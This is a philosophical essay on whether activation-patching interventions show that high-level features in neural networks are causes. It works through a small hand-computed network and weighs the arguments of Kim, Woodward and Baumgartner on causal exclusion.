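# Do interventions on neural activity show that high-level features are causes?

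## The question and the experiment

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and outputs a single number, its activation. A large language model produces a huge number of activations each time it runs, and a person would learn almost nothing from reading a list of them. Researchers who study the insides of networks therefore describe sets of activations, or neural activity, in terms of what they represent. They may say that the activity at one layer encodes that the subject of the sentence is plural, or that the activity at another layer encodes that two items are the same. These descriptions refer to high-level features, which are properties of the network's state described in terms of the task or the world instead of the units.

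Many of these researchers also say that features cause what the network does. Their field is called mechanistic interpretability, a name that *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces to causal mechanisms, the functions that turn causes into effects. A clear example is *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023). It tested the hypothesis that the language model BERT encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural in a small part of the activity of some layer. Manipulating that part had predictable effects on how accurately BERT conjugated verbs, and the paper concludes that the encoding determines BERT's ability to conjugate them. Later work studies larger models and other features. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports interventions on subject number in a range of language models, the largest with 32 billion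 parameters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic.

In these experiments, researchers never change a feature by itself. They change activations, and the feature changes with them. It is therefore less clear than it seems whether the experiments can show that the feature itself caused any of the change in the output.

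### A network small enough to compute by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a short example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The task comes from research on infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched, and "no" if only one pair matches. In the network's version, the objects are four numbers, X1 to X4, each 0 or 1. The input (1,1,1,0) has a matching first pair and a mismatched second pair, so the right answer is "no".

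The network has two hidden layers of four units each, H1 to H4 and K1 to K4, and one output, Y. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

```
H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2)              H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4)              H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)

K1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4)    K2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
K3 = ReLU(H1 + H2)              K4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)

Y  = ReLU(K1 + K2 − 0.99·K3 − 0.99·K4)
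```

The answer is "yes" if Y is 0 and "no" if Y is above 0. The sum H1 + H2 is the size of the difference within the first pair, and H3 + H4 is the size of the difference within the second. For the input (1,1,1,0), the first hidden layer is (0,0,1,0) and the second is (0,1,0,1), so Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer is correctly "no".

The minus signs before the two 0.99s need a word, because the output weights also circulate without them. With plus signs, two mismatched pairs such as (1,0,1,0) would give Y = 1.98 and a wrong "no"; with minus signs the sum comes to −1.98, ReLU turns it into 0, and the answer is "yes". In a longer treatment of the theory behind the example, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, build a larger network for the same task, and their formula for its output subtracts both terms. (The subtraction is there for inputs other than 0 and 1,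 where two pairs can differ by unequal amounts.)

The feature "the second pair is the same" can be treated as a variable with two values, "same" when the activations H3 and H4 are equal and "different" when they are not. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, only three patterns of (H3, H4) occur. The pattern is (0,0) when X3 and X4 match, (1,0) when X3 is 1 and X4 is 0, and (0,1) when X3 is 0 and X4 is 1. A pattern that makes a feature take a given value is called a realiser of that value, so "same" has one realiser here and "different" has two. The feature supervenes on the two activations, which means that it cannot change unless they do, although they can change without changing the feature, as when (1,0) becomes (0,1) and the pair is still different.

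Interpretability researchers also use "feature" in a geometrical sense. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a subspace, roughly a set of directions in the space of a layer's possible states, and treats whether the subspace means anything as a separate empirical question. From here on, "feature" always means the property described in task terms.

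Defining what it means to change a variable requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with a function for each that computes its value from other variables. The network is already a causal model, with thirteen variables and the formulas above as the functions of all but the inputs. The obvious algorithm for the task is another causal model, with only seven variables: the four inputs, B1, B2 and the answer C. B1 is 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 otherwise, B2 does the same for the last two, and C is 1, for "yes", if B1 equals B2. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding the function that normally computes it. Variables upstream keep their values, and variables downstream are computed as usual. For example, on the input (1,1,1,0), B1 is 1 and B2 is normally 0 because the last two inputs differ. Setting B2 to 1 makes it equal to B1, which changes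 C from 0 to 1.

### Activation patching

An experimenter can set B2 directly in the algorithm, where it is a variable, but the network has no unit for it, so she has to intervene on the activations. The usual method is activation patching, in which she replaces activations during one run with those recorded on another and observes the output. In the literature on causal models, this procedure is called an interchange intervention.

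Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the steps with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the internal activations. She then runs it on the base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the activations at one place, such as the output of one layer, with the saved ones, and the later layers compute from those. Finally, she checks whether the score for "Paris" is higher and the score for "Rome" lower than in an ordinary run on the base prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) counts three passes through the network: one on each prompt and one with the patch. In practice, researchers repeat the patched run for many layers and positions to find where a patch affects the answer.

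The source prompt determines which feature the patch varies. The activations from a run on the Colosseum prompt carry information including the language of the sentence, the fact that it describes a location, and the landmark. A source prompt about the Louvre differs from the base only in the landmark. An Italian prompt about the Colosseum would vary only the language, so a patch from it would locate a different part of the network. This selectivity is an advantage over ablation, the older technique of setting activations to zero, which disturbs everything they carry at once. It also limits what a positive result means. Heimersheim and Nanda take such a result to show that the activations process the difference between the two prompts, and only for prompts like the ones in the experiment.

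The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Patching from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activations are sufficient for the behaviour, while patching the other way tests whether they are necessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates the tests slightly differently, using interchange interventions to test sufficiency and ablation to test necessity. The small network shows one risk of using ablation this way. Setting H3 and H4 to zero gives (0,0), which is the realiser of "same", so an experimenter who meant to delete the information about the second pair would instead have set the feature to one of its two values.

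Here is patching on the small network, with H3 and H4 as the target.

| Base input | Patch into (H3, H4) | K1 to K4 | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,0) | none; they read (1,0) | (0,1,0,1) | 0.01 | no |
| (1,1,1,0) | (0,0), from source (1,1,0,0) | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | yes |
| (1,1,1,0) | (0,1), from source (1,1,0,1) | (0,1,0,1) | 0.01 | no |
| (1,0,1,0) | none; they read (1,0) | (0,0,1,1) | 0 | yes |
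| (1,0,1,0) | (0,0), from source (1,1,0,0) | (1,0,1,0) | 0.01 | no |

When the first pair matches, patching in the realiser of "same" changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Patching in the other realiser of "different" changes both activations but not the answer. When the first pair is mismatched, the change from different to same turns "yes" into "no". These results agree with the algorithm, in which we predict the patched answer by setting B2 to its value on the source input and computing C. There are sixteen possible inputs, and the prediction is correct for all 256 combinations of base and source, because the second hidden layer depends on H3 and H4 only through their sum, which is 0 for "same" and 1 for both realisers of "different".

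Trained networks are less tidy than this example. Geiger and colleagues cite earlier work on a network that learned a version of this task from data. No set of units in that network matched B1 or B2 directly. The match appeared only after a rotation, which changes the axes used to measure a layer's activity. The rotation adds a step to the experiment and eventually creates a difficulty, but the logic of the test stays the same.

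### From a changed output to a cause

Researchers hypothesise that some neural activity realises a feature, and that the feature plays a certain part in an algorithm. They patch the activity, and if the output changes as it would in the algorithm had the feature changed, they conclude that the feature is a cause of the output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes the standard similarly, saying that a causal claim about a high-level variable must be tested by checking whether an intervention changes behaviour as the high-level model predicts. The inference examined here relies on the counterfactual theory of causation, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis and holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interpretability researchers usually take this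 theory for granted and consider its benefits but not its pitfalls.

"The feature is a cause" can mean at least three things, and it helps to keep them apart:

- These activations affect the output.
- The feature that the activations realise affects the output.
- The network normally uses that feature to arrive at its output.

Patching establishes the claim about activations, about as firmly as an experiment can. In the second row of the table, the two runs have the same input, the same weights, and the same values of H1 and H2. The experimenter changed only H3, from 1 to 0, and the answer changed.

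The claim about the feature needs more evidence, as a damaged copy of the network shows. Suppose someone has set all of H4's outgoing weights to 0, so that H4 has no effect on the second hidden layer. On the base input (1,1,1,0), this copy behaves like the original: Y is 0.01, and a patch of (0,0) brings it to 0. But a patch of (0,1) also brings Y to 0, although the feature still has the value "different". The damaged network's output depends on whether X3 is greater than X4, and an experimenter who tried only the (0,0) patch would not have noticed. Ordinary testing would catch the fault here, since the copy gives the wrong answer on (1,1,0,1). It would be easier to miss in a large model, where nobody has a list of all the realisers of "the subject is plural".

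So the patch that changes the activations but not the answer is better evidence for the feature than the patch that flips the answer. But a sceptic can accept every result in the table and still hold that the activations are the only causes and that the feature is just a convenient way of classifying them. More patches of the same kind will not persuade the sceptic, who already agrees on what their results will be.

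The claim about normal use concerns runs in which nobody intervenes. Merely finding the feature in the activity does not support it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare the case to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, one might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no reason to think that the pond represents the word. Intervention is better evidence because it shows that the activity can affect behaviour, but it does not settle whether the activity does so in ordinary operation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model refusing harmful requests. If replacing the activity at some layer changes how often the model refuses, this shows only that intervening there affects refusal under the test conditions. It does not follow that the experimenter has found the mechanism by which the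 model ordinarily refuses, or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack.

The claim about normal use is easy to check for the small network. The only route from X3 and X4 to the output goes through H3 and H4, and every patched state is one that some ordinary input would have produced. For example, (1,1,1,0) with a patch of (0,0) has the same hidden activations as (1,1,0,0). Neither point holds for a trained language model, where a patch can combine activations from two runs into a state that no input would produce. The predicted output may then arrive by a route that the network does not otherwise use.

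Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, include this possibility in a short list of assumptions behind any causal claim from patching: the components under study must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant, and the measure of behaviour must reflect the property of interest. They reviewed ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a section stating its assumptions. Five offered a good test score as causal support without saying what would make it count as such, and three more did so in part. As Lin and Liu acknowledge, ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common this practice is. A second audit, of thirty papers, also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where one would not expect to find it. Whatever the counts, a score shows the result of an intervention,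 and inferring the reason for that result requires an assumption.

### Minds, brains and networks

Philosophers face a version of this problem in the debate about mental causation. When someone wants to raise her hand and it goes up, the wanting seems to be the cause. But her mental state supervenes on her brain state, and if the brain state is enough to move the hand, it is hard to see what causal role the wanting has. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) raises the same puzzle for any system with levels of description. When a video plays on a computer, is the cause the activity in the chip or the video-player program? A feature is related to its activations as the program is to the chip or, assuming supervenience, as the mental state is to the brain.

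Artificial neural networks allow experiments that brains do not. Neuroscientists intervene on brains with drugs, with electrical or magnetic stimulation, and with light that switches genetically modified cells on and off. None of these methods comes close to recording the complete state of a group of neurons on one occasion and writing it into the same brain on another, while leaving everything else unchanged. Researchers do this routinely in networks. Geiger and colleagues point out that one can measure and manipulate the smallest variables of a network with perfect precision, unlike those of brains, weather or economies. An experimenter can run the same input a thousand times and alter one activation each time. She can also try every realiser in turn, as in the table, which nobody has been able to do for a desire.

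Such access removes many practical doubts, but it also shows that better data won't settle the philosophical one. For the small network, there are no low-level facts left to find out. Everything it does on any input, with any patch, follows from the formulas above, yet one can still ask whether "same" caused the answer or H3 and H4 did. Interventionism, the account of causation closest to what experimenters do, seems to offer a way to decide. As Millière and Buckner state it, one variable is a direct cause of another if and only if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while all other variables stay fixed. H3 meets this condition as a cause of K2, a unit in the next layer. On (1,1,1,0), setting H3 to 0 and holding everything else but K2 fixed changes K2 from 1 to 0. For the feature, meeting the condition would mean changing "different" to "same" while H3 and H4 keep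 the values that make the pair different.

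## Why a feature cannot be changed while its neurons are held fixed

No experiment can change the feature while holding H3 and H4 fixed, because their values determine whether the pair counts as the same. In the debate about mental causation, Jaegwon Kim argued that mental properties cause nothing physical unless they are themselves physical properties. In 2009 Michael Baumgartner reached the same conclusion from interventionism, the theory that had seemed to avoid it.

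### Kim's exclusion argument

Non-reductive physicalists hold that only physical things exist and that physical facts determine all other facts, but that mental properties are not physical properties. Kim (2002) argues in *Précis of Mind in a Physical World* that they cannot also hold that the mind affects the body. His argument has four main premises, and each has a counterpart for the network.

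Distinctness is the premise that a mental property is not identical with the physical property that realises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the usual reason for accepting it, which is that a person and an octopus can both be in pain although their nervous systems are very different. In the network, "different" cannot be identical with the pattern (1,0), because it also occurs with (0,1). The argument is weaker for "same", because only (0,0) realises it when inputs are limited to 0 and 1.

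Supervenience is a widely accepted hypothesis about brains, but it is true by definition for the network, because "the second pair is the same" just means that H3 and H4 are equal.

Completeness, in Kim's wording, is the premise that a physical event with a cause at some time has a physical cause at that time. The network satisfies a stronger condition, because the four values in the first hidden layer and the weights together determine the answer. A person can therefore work out the answer from them without consulting the feature.

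The remaining premise is that there is no systematic overdetermination. Two members of a firing squad overdetermine a death if both hit the victim and either shot alone would have been enough. This happens now and then, but it would be strange if every effect of a mental event had two such causes.

Suppose that on the input (1,1,1,0) the feature "different" causes the answer "no". By completeness, the activations are also a sufficient cause of that answer, and by distinctness, the feature and the activations are two separate causes. Kim assumes that an effect has two sufficient causes at once only in cases of overdetermination, and he has ruled out overdetermination as a general pattern. So the feature and the activations cannot both be causes, and since the activations are a cause by completeness, the feature is not.

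Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, reconstruct Kim's reasoning line by line and find two uses for supervenience. It guarantees that every mental event has a physical base that competes with it as a cause. It also supports the premise about overdetermination, because overdetermining causes must be independent and nothing is independent of its own base. They also find that one of Kim's two versions of the argument does not need completeness and relies on the idea that whatever guarantees a cause of an effect also causes that effect.

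The premise about overdetermination is the easiest to question. *The Exclusion Problem*, a chapter in a book on mental causation, states that two events overdetermine an effect only if the effect would still have occurred had either event occurred without the other. If the pair had been different without the pattern (1,0), the pattern would have been (0,1) and the answer would still have been "no". But (1,0) could not have occurred without the pair being different. Logicians usually count a conditional as true when its "if" clause is impossible, so the network technically meets the condition. Some philosophers require more than technical truth, and by their standard the feature and the activations do not overdetermine the answer.

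The chapter itself responds by denying the other conditional. If someone's headache were realised by different nerve fibres, those fibres might lack the right connections, and her hand might not move towards the aspirin. This fits the damaged copy of the network, in which H4 has no effect, but not the intact one, in which (0,1) has exactly the same effect as (1,0). Still, the intact network does not have two independent causes, as a firing squad does. Independent causes coinciding on every run would be absurd, but (1,0) automatically makes the two values differ, so even if this is overdetermination, it seems unobjectionable.

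Kim's solution is to give up distinctness. He would define a property by its causal role, find the states that fill the role, and explain how they do so. The small network allows all three steps. "Different" is the state that arises when X3 and X4 differ and that reverses the answer a matching pair would have produced. Its realisers are (1,0) and (0,1), and both work because the next layer responds only to the sum of the two values. On Kim's view, when a run produces (1,0), that instance of "different" is the same state as that instance of (1,0), so there is no second cause to exclude.

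### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

Interventionism seemed to avoid this competition between causes, because it defines causes only by what would change in an experiment. James Woodward (2003) defines X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution while all other variables in the set stay fixed. X is a contributing cause if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y while all variables off the chain stay fixed. H3, for example, is a contributing cause of Y through K2.

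The definition depends on what counts as an intervention. Let I be whatever the experimenter uses to change X, such as a patch. Woodward sets four conditions:

- I causes X.
- I takes control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
- I is statistically independent of any variable that causes Y along a path avoiding X.

The last two conditions rule out misleading experiments. Low air pressure makes a barometer's reading fall and also brings storms. If someone lowered the reading by lowering the pressure around the barometer, a storm might follow, even though the barometer has no effect on the weather.

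An intervention is fat-handed if, besides its target, it changes another variable that can affect the outcome without acting through the target. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether H3 affects the answer on (1,1,1,0), but her tool always writes to H3 and H4 together. She changes their values from (1,0) to (0,1), sees that the answer is still "no", and wrongly concludes that H3 has no effect. Setting H3 alone to 0 gives "yes", but her change to H4 cancelled that effect.

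In the damaged copy, the same tool leads her to the opposite mistake. On the input (1,1,0,1), changing (0,1) to (1,0) turns "yes" into "no", so H4 appears to matter even though its outgoing weights are all 0. In both cases she needs a tool that writes to one unit at a time.

### Baumgartner's argument

Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, applies Woodward's conditions to a property and its realiser. He assumes that Woodward's definition is correct, that the higher-level property supervenes on a lower-level state without being identical with it, and that the lower-level state is causally relevant to the effect. With the network's feature, activations and answer in these roles, the derivation goes as follows:

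1. Supervenience is not causation, so the feature and the activations do not cause each other.
2. The activations affect the answer, so they do so by a route that does not go through the feature.
3. By Woodward's fourth condition, an intervention on the feature must be statistically independent of the activations.
4. Anything that changes the feature also changes the activations.
5. So there is no possible intervention on the feature with respect to the answer, and by Woodward's definition the feature does not cause the answer.

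The feature also fails the part of the definition that requires the activations to stay fixed while the feature changes. Leaving the activations out of the causal model does not help. Blanchard (2023) points out in *The causal efficacy of composites* that Woodward's conditions on interventions do not depend on which variables the model includes, so they apply to causes that it omits.

Every manipulation of a feature is fat-handed. A narrower tool solved the experimenter's problem with H3 and H4, but no tool could change a feature without changing its realiser. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* uses fat-handed interventions to explain how levels are related without supposing that one level causes changes in another.

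Baumgartner's argument implies that the impossibility of the experiment counts against the feature, because he concludes that a cause must be something on which an intervention is possible. He considers the alternative reading, on which X causes Y as long as Y would change if someone intervened on X. On that reading, a causal claim would be automatically true whenever the intervention was impossible. For example, nobody can intervene on the first human step on the Moon with respect to Neil Armstrong's step off the lunar module, because they are the same event, so the event would cause itself. In 2008 Woodward suggested instead that a causal claim lacks a clear sense if the intervention it requires is impossible. This would not support the claim that the feature is a cause, because it would make the claim meaningless instead of false.

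Baumgartner says his premises are weaker than Kim's, and in two respects they are. One is that he does not need to rule out systematic overdetermination. In his example, neuron A always makes neurons B and C fire, and either of them is enough to make D fire. In a laboratory, one could keep C silent and stimulate B, or keep B silent and stimulate C, and D would fire each time. Interventionism therefore counts both B and C as causes of D, however regularly they occur together. A feature does not count as a cause, because nobody can separate it from its realiser in this way, and that would be true even if overdetermination were common.

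Baumgartner's argument also does not require the lower-level cause to be sufficient for its effect. Language models often choose the next word at random, according to computed probabilities, so the activations make a word more or less likely without guaranteeing it. Kim's premise about sufficient causes does not directly fit such a case, but Baumgartner's argument applies unchanged.

But Baumgartner's first premise is an entire theory of causation, which Kim's argument does not require. Someone can accept everything Baumgartner assumes about brains or networks and still reject his conclusion by rejecting Woodward's conditions. Kim's remedy also fits Baumgartner's argument less well, because it treats particular instances as identical, such as this run's "different" and this run's (1,0), while Woodward's definition relates variables. The feature has two values and the pair of activations has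 three patterns, so they remain different variables even if their instances coincide on every run.

### The attempt on the small network

On the input (1,1,0,0), both pairs match and the answer is "yes". The aim is to change the second pair from "same" to "different" while holding H3 and H4 at 0.

| Change to the run | (H3, H4) | Feature | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) | same | 0 | yes |
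| X3 to 1, with H3 and H4 frozen | (0,0) | same | 0 | yes |
| K2 and K4 to 1, with H3 and H4 frozen | (0,0) | same | 0.01 | no |
| H3 to 1 | (1,0) | different | 0.01 | no |
| H4 to 1 | (0,1) | different | 0.01 | no |

Changing X3 makes the input pair different, but the hidden layer still encodes a matching pair. Changing K2 and K4 produces the answer that "different" would have produced, without changing the feature. The last two changes change the feature, but only by changing a neuron that was supposed to be held fixed.

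An experimenter could also add the feature to the causal model as a fourteenth variable and set it to "different" by hand. The answer would still be "yes", because no formula in the network uses the new variable. This would not be evidence that the feature has no effect. A variable set to "different" while H3 and H4 are equal no longer represents the feature, so she has not changed the feature and cannot observe what changing it would do.

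Holding the feature fixed creates a similar problem for the neurons. Suppose we hold the feature at "different" on the input (1,1,1,0) and vary the activations. If we allow only patterns that ordinary inputs produce, the activations can change only from (1,0) to (0,1), and the answer remains "no". So the activations make no difference while the feature is fixed, and the feature cannot change while the activations are fixed. If the model includes both, neither counts as a cause of the answer.

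The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar objection by LePore and Loewer in an earlier debate about mental causation. They argued that a test requiring all physical properties to stay fixed is too demanding, because the matching test, with mental properties fixed, would make physical properties irrelevant too. Antony replied that the two cases are not symmetrical on the theory of mind LePore and Loewer were defending, because that theory gives no way to determine what a decision would have caused without its physical properties. Her reply does not apply to the small network, where the formulas give the result for either realiser. Baumgartner's argument avoids the symmetry by assuming from the start that the lower-level state is a cause.

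### What this means for activation patching

The argument does not undermine activation patching. A patch that writes new values into H3 and H4 meets all four of Woodward's conditions for an intervention on that pair of activations. It overrides their usual causes, and it affects the answer only through them. Baumgartner's argument depends on results of this kind, since one of its premises is that the lower-level state affects the outcome.

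The argument rules out reading the result as the answer's response to an intervention, in Woodward's sense, on the feature. In a parallel example from Baumgartner, Shamus believes that speculative assets promise high profits and is reaching for the phone to call his banker. Someone tells him that a credit crunch has hurt those profits, and his arm relaxes. In ordinary speech, telling him this counts as intervening on his belief, but it doesn't meet Woodward's conditions because the news also changed his brain state, which is another cause of what his muscles do. Likewise, a patch that turns "different" into "same" is an intervention on the feature only in the everyday sense.

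Better experiments can remove ordinary fat-handedness, in which an intervention changes a second feature along with its target, but they cannot avoid changing the neurons that realise the target. Suppose a patch meant to make a sentence's subject plural also changes the tense that the activity encodes. The verb may then change because of the tense, so the experimenter should look for a source sentence that differs only in number. The patch also changes the activations that realise "plural", which is not a fault in the experiment because changing them is the only way to make the subject plural. Only the change in tense is a confound, and experimenters cannot excuse it by pointing out that some changes in activation are unavoidable.

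The control patch from (1,0) to (0,1) does not meet Baumgartner's objection either. It leaves the feature unchanged, and the patches that do change the feature also change its realiser. Together, the patches show that the answer varies with the feature. The objection puts in doubt whether this dependence amounts to causation by the feature, and that depends on how an intervention is defined.

### How far the worry spreads

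Blanchard observes that Kim's and Baumgartner's arguments apply to biological and social properties as much as to mental ones, provided these properties are distinct from their physical bases. The arguments can therefore apply to a network's features even if the network has no mental states.

The same is true of quantities defined without reference to the task. The sum of H3 and H4 cannot change while both stay fixed, and a sum of 1 has more than one realiser, so by Baumgartner's reasoning the sum is not a cause of K2. By the same reasoning, the total weight of the passengers in a lift does not set off the overload alarm, because the total cannot change while each passenger's weight stays the same. The experiments on subject number in BERT manipulated positions along certain directions in a layer's activity. Such a position is a weighted sum of activations, so it would not count as a cause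 either.

Blanchard then extends the worry to every composite object. This is the first step towards his main claim, that interventionism must either deny that composite objects cause anything or credit some of them with effects that only their parts have. Suppose someone fires a gun at close range and the victim dies. The gun cannot go from not firing to firing unless the states of some of its particles change. The gun's particles also affect the exact physical state of the victim's body by routes that bypass the firing, treated as a separate variable. (Even atoms in the handle exert a tiny gravitational pull on the victim.) An intervention on the firing would have to be independent of the particles, which is impossible, so interventionism implies that firing the gun does not cause the death. The argument requires the firing to be distinct from the states of the particles, which Blanchard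 defends as before, by noting that many arrangements of particles would count as the gun firing.

If Kim is right, his exclusion argument also applies to the neurons of a network. When a computer runs the small network, many slightly different physical states of the chip can store the value 1 for H3. H3 is therefore related to the chip's particles as "different" is related to H3 and H4, so the activations that excluded the feature are not causes either. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, raised this worry by asking whether Kim's argument makes all causation above fundamental physics an illusion, with every apparent causal power draining down to the bottom level.

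Many philosophers take the spread as a sign that Kim's argument proves too much. Others reply that the causal role of biological or geological properties can also be questioned. Blanchard thinks the spread is a bigger problem for interventionists, because it suggests that their theory cannot account for ordinary causes such as gunshots. The spread also removes the reason to treat only the neurons as causes when interpreting patching. Anyone who says that H3 affects the answer when the network runs on a real chip already allows H3 to change together with its physical realisers, and needs a further reason not to allow the same for "different". Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, accepts that upper-level variables would be causally inert if interventions on them had to leave their realisers unchanged, and argues for dropping that requirement.

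## Replies that let the neurons change with the feature

To drop that requirement, we have to redefine an intervention so that a patch that turns "different" into "same" can count as an intervention on the feature even though it also changes H3 and H4. Woodward (2011) defends this redefinition in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, arguing that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what an experimenter should hold fixed.

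### Woodward's amendment

Experimenters hold variables fixed to rule out rival explanations. Someone who patches H3 and H4 to study the second pair leaves H1 and H2 alone, because changing those could by itself have produced the new answer. This precaution makes sense only if the variables can vary separately. Woodward calls this condition independent fixability. A set of variables meets it if interventions could set each one to any of its possible values, whatever values the others have.

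The feature and its activations cannot vary separately. The feature has two values and (H3, H4) has three ordinary patterns, so if they could vary separately there would be six combinations. Only three are possible, and changing the feature while holding the activations fixed would require one of the impossible ones. Woodward concludes that an experiment is no worse for lacking a control that nobody could carry out.

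In 2013 Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, set out what the amended theory would have to look like, partly by reconstructing it from Woodward's remarks. An intervention on X with respect to Y must still cause X and take control of it. The other two conditions now contain an exemption:

- Every causal path from the intervention to Y goes through X, or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition.
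- The intervention is statistically independent of every cause of Y, except causes on a path through X or through such a related variable.

X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention of this kind on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while all other variables stay fixed, except those related to X or Y by supervenience or definition. The definition of a contributing cause has the same exception.

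On the input (1,1,1,0), a patch of (0,0) changes the feature from "different" to "same" and the answer from "no" to "yes". The patch affects the answer only through H3 and H4, which are exempt, and leaves H1 and H2 at 0. The feature therefore counts as a contributing cause of the answer. It also counts as a direct cause of K2, which falls from 1 to 0 even if the experimenter freezes the rest of the second hidden layer.

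The exemption covers only neurons that realise the feature. Suppose the experimenter overwrites the whole first hidden layer with its values from the source input (1,0,1,1), which are (1,0,0,0). The second pair becomes "same" as she intended, but the first pair becomes "different" and the answer stays "no". She might wrongly conclude that the second pair doesn't matter. The amended definition still requires her to control for H1, because H1 does not realise anything about the second pair. She also could not set the feature by hand as an extra variable, since Woodward requires the realiser to change in a way that is consistent with the feature's new value.

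He supports the exemption with two cases in which nobody would ask for the missing control. The first is total cholesterol, which is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which helps to prevent it. A researcher who held both amounts fixed could not change the total, but this is no reason to say that the total has no effect. The second is medical trials. Giving a patient a drug and giving her a substance with a certain chemical structure are the same act, described at different levels of detail. No trial varies the drug while holding its chemistry fixed, and no researcher concludes from this that the drug is useless.

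However, a definition that requires only *some* intervention to have an effect can be too generous. Blanchard objects that the amended theory attributes to composite objects causal abilities that belong only to their parts. A similar problem arises in the damaged copy of the network, where H4 has no effect on the next layer. On (1,1,1,0), changing (1,0) to (0,0) changes the answer, so "different" counts as a cause under the amended test. But the whole effect is due to H3, and the other realiser of "different" gives the answer "yes". In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward adds the condition that all or almost all realisers of a value must have the same effect, which the intact network meets but the damaged copy does not.

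### Baumgartner's rejoinder

Baumgartner accepts that the amended definitions allow a supervening property to be a cause, but he objects that they give no evidence that it is one. He thinks Woodward's examples work for a reason that does not apply to the mind.

Total cholesterol is just the sum of the two kinds. "Total cholesterol causes heart disease" and "the two kinds of cholesterol affect heart disease" describe one physiological process in more or less detail, so there is no second process that could confound the experiment. The drug trial is similar, because the researcher assumes that the drug cures people through its chemistry. Non-reductive physicalists, however, treat a mental property as distinct from its base, and some add that it has causal powers the base lacks. To test whether one of two distinct properties is a cause, we normally vary it while holding the other fixed. Making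 an exception for the mind requires the further principle that a property cannot confound a test of another property that non-reductively supervenes on it. Baumgartner claims only that this principle needs an argument and that the cholesterol example does not supply one.

He then compares two hypotheses about what happens when someone decides to act. On the first, the decision and the brain state that realises it both affect the motor system. On the second, which philosophers call epiphenomenalism, only the brain state does, and the decision just accompanies it. The hypotheses differ about what would happen if the decision changed and the brain state did not. Supervenience rules this out, so no possible experiment can distinguish them. The amended theory still always favours the first hypothesis, because it counts a supervening property as a cause whenever changing it goes with a change in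 the effect.

According to Baumgartner, this preference can be understood in two ways. It may be a claim about the world, that idle accompaniments of this kind never exist. That is a bold claim to build into a definition, and an epiphenomenalist has every reason to reject it. Or it may be a convention for drawing diagrams, which is harmless but proves nothing about the mind. One could equally adopt the convention of drawing the fewest arrows that fit the data, and every supervening property would then count as idle.

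Baumgartner also sees a limit on how far a property's own influence reaches. If K1 to K4 stay fixed, no change to the feature can alter the answer, so the feature directly causes changes only in the second hidden layer. If another layer were inserted before that one, the feature's direct influence would end at the new layer. Baumgartner thinks this leaves a mental property very little causal autonomy, since after the first step its influence merges with that of its physical base. Eronen and Brooks (2014), in *Interventionism and Supervenience*, reply that this matters only if direct causes have a special metaphysical status, which Woodward denies. The feature remains a contributing cause of the answer however many layers are inserted.

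### Two causal graphs for one network

The same two hypotheses are available for the small network.

```
The feature is a cause

   patch ──> feature ─────┐
   patch ──> (H3, H4) ────┴──> K1 to K4 ──> answer

The feature is an idle accompaniment

   patch ──> feature
   patch ──> (H3, H4) ───────> K1 to K4 ──> answer
```

In both graphs, the feature supervenes on H3 and H4, and the patch changes it along with them. The only difference is that one graph has an arrow from the feature to the second hidden layer. The table shows what each graph implies for the input (1,1,1,0), where the unpatched answer is "no".

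| Test | With the arrow | Without the arrow | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (0,0), so that the feature becomes "same" | "yes" | "yes" | yes |
| Patch (0,1), so that it stays "different" | "no" | "no" | yes |
| Patch (1,1), which no ordinary input produces | "no" | "no" | yes |
| Make the feature "same" and keep (1,0) | the answer may change | "no" | no |

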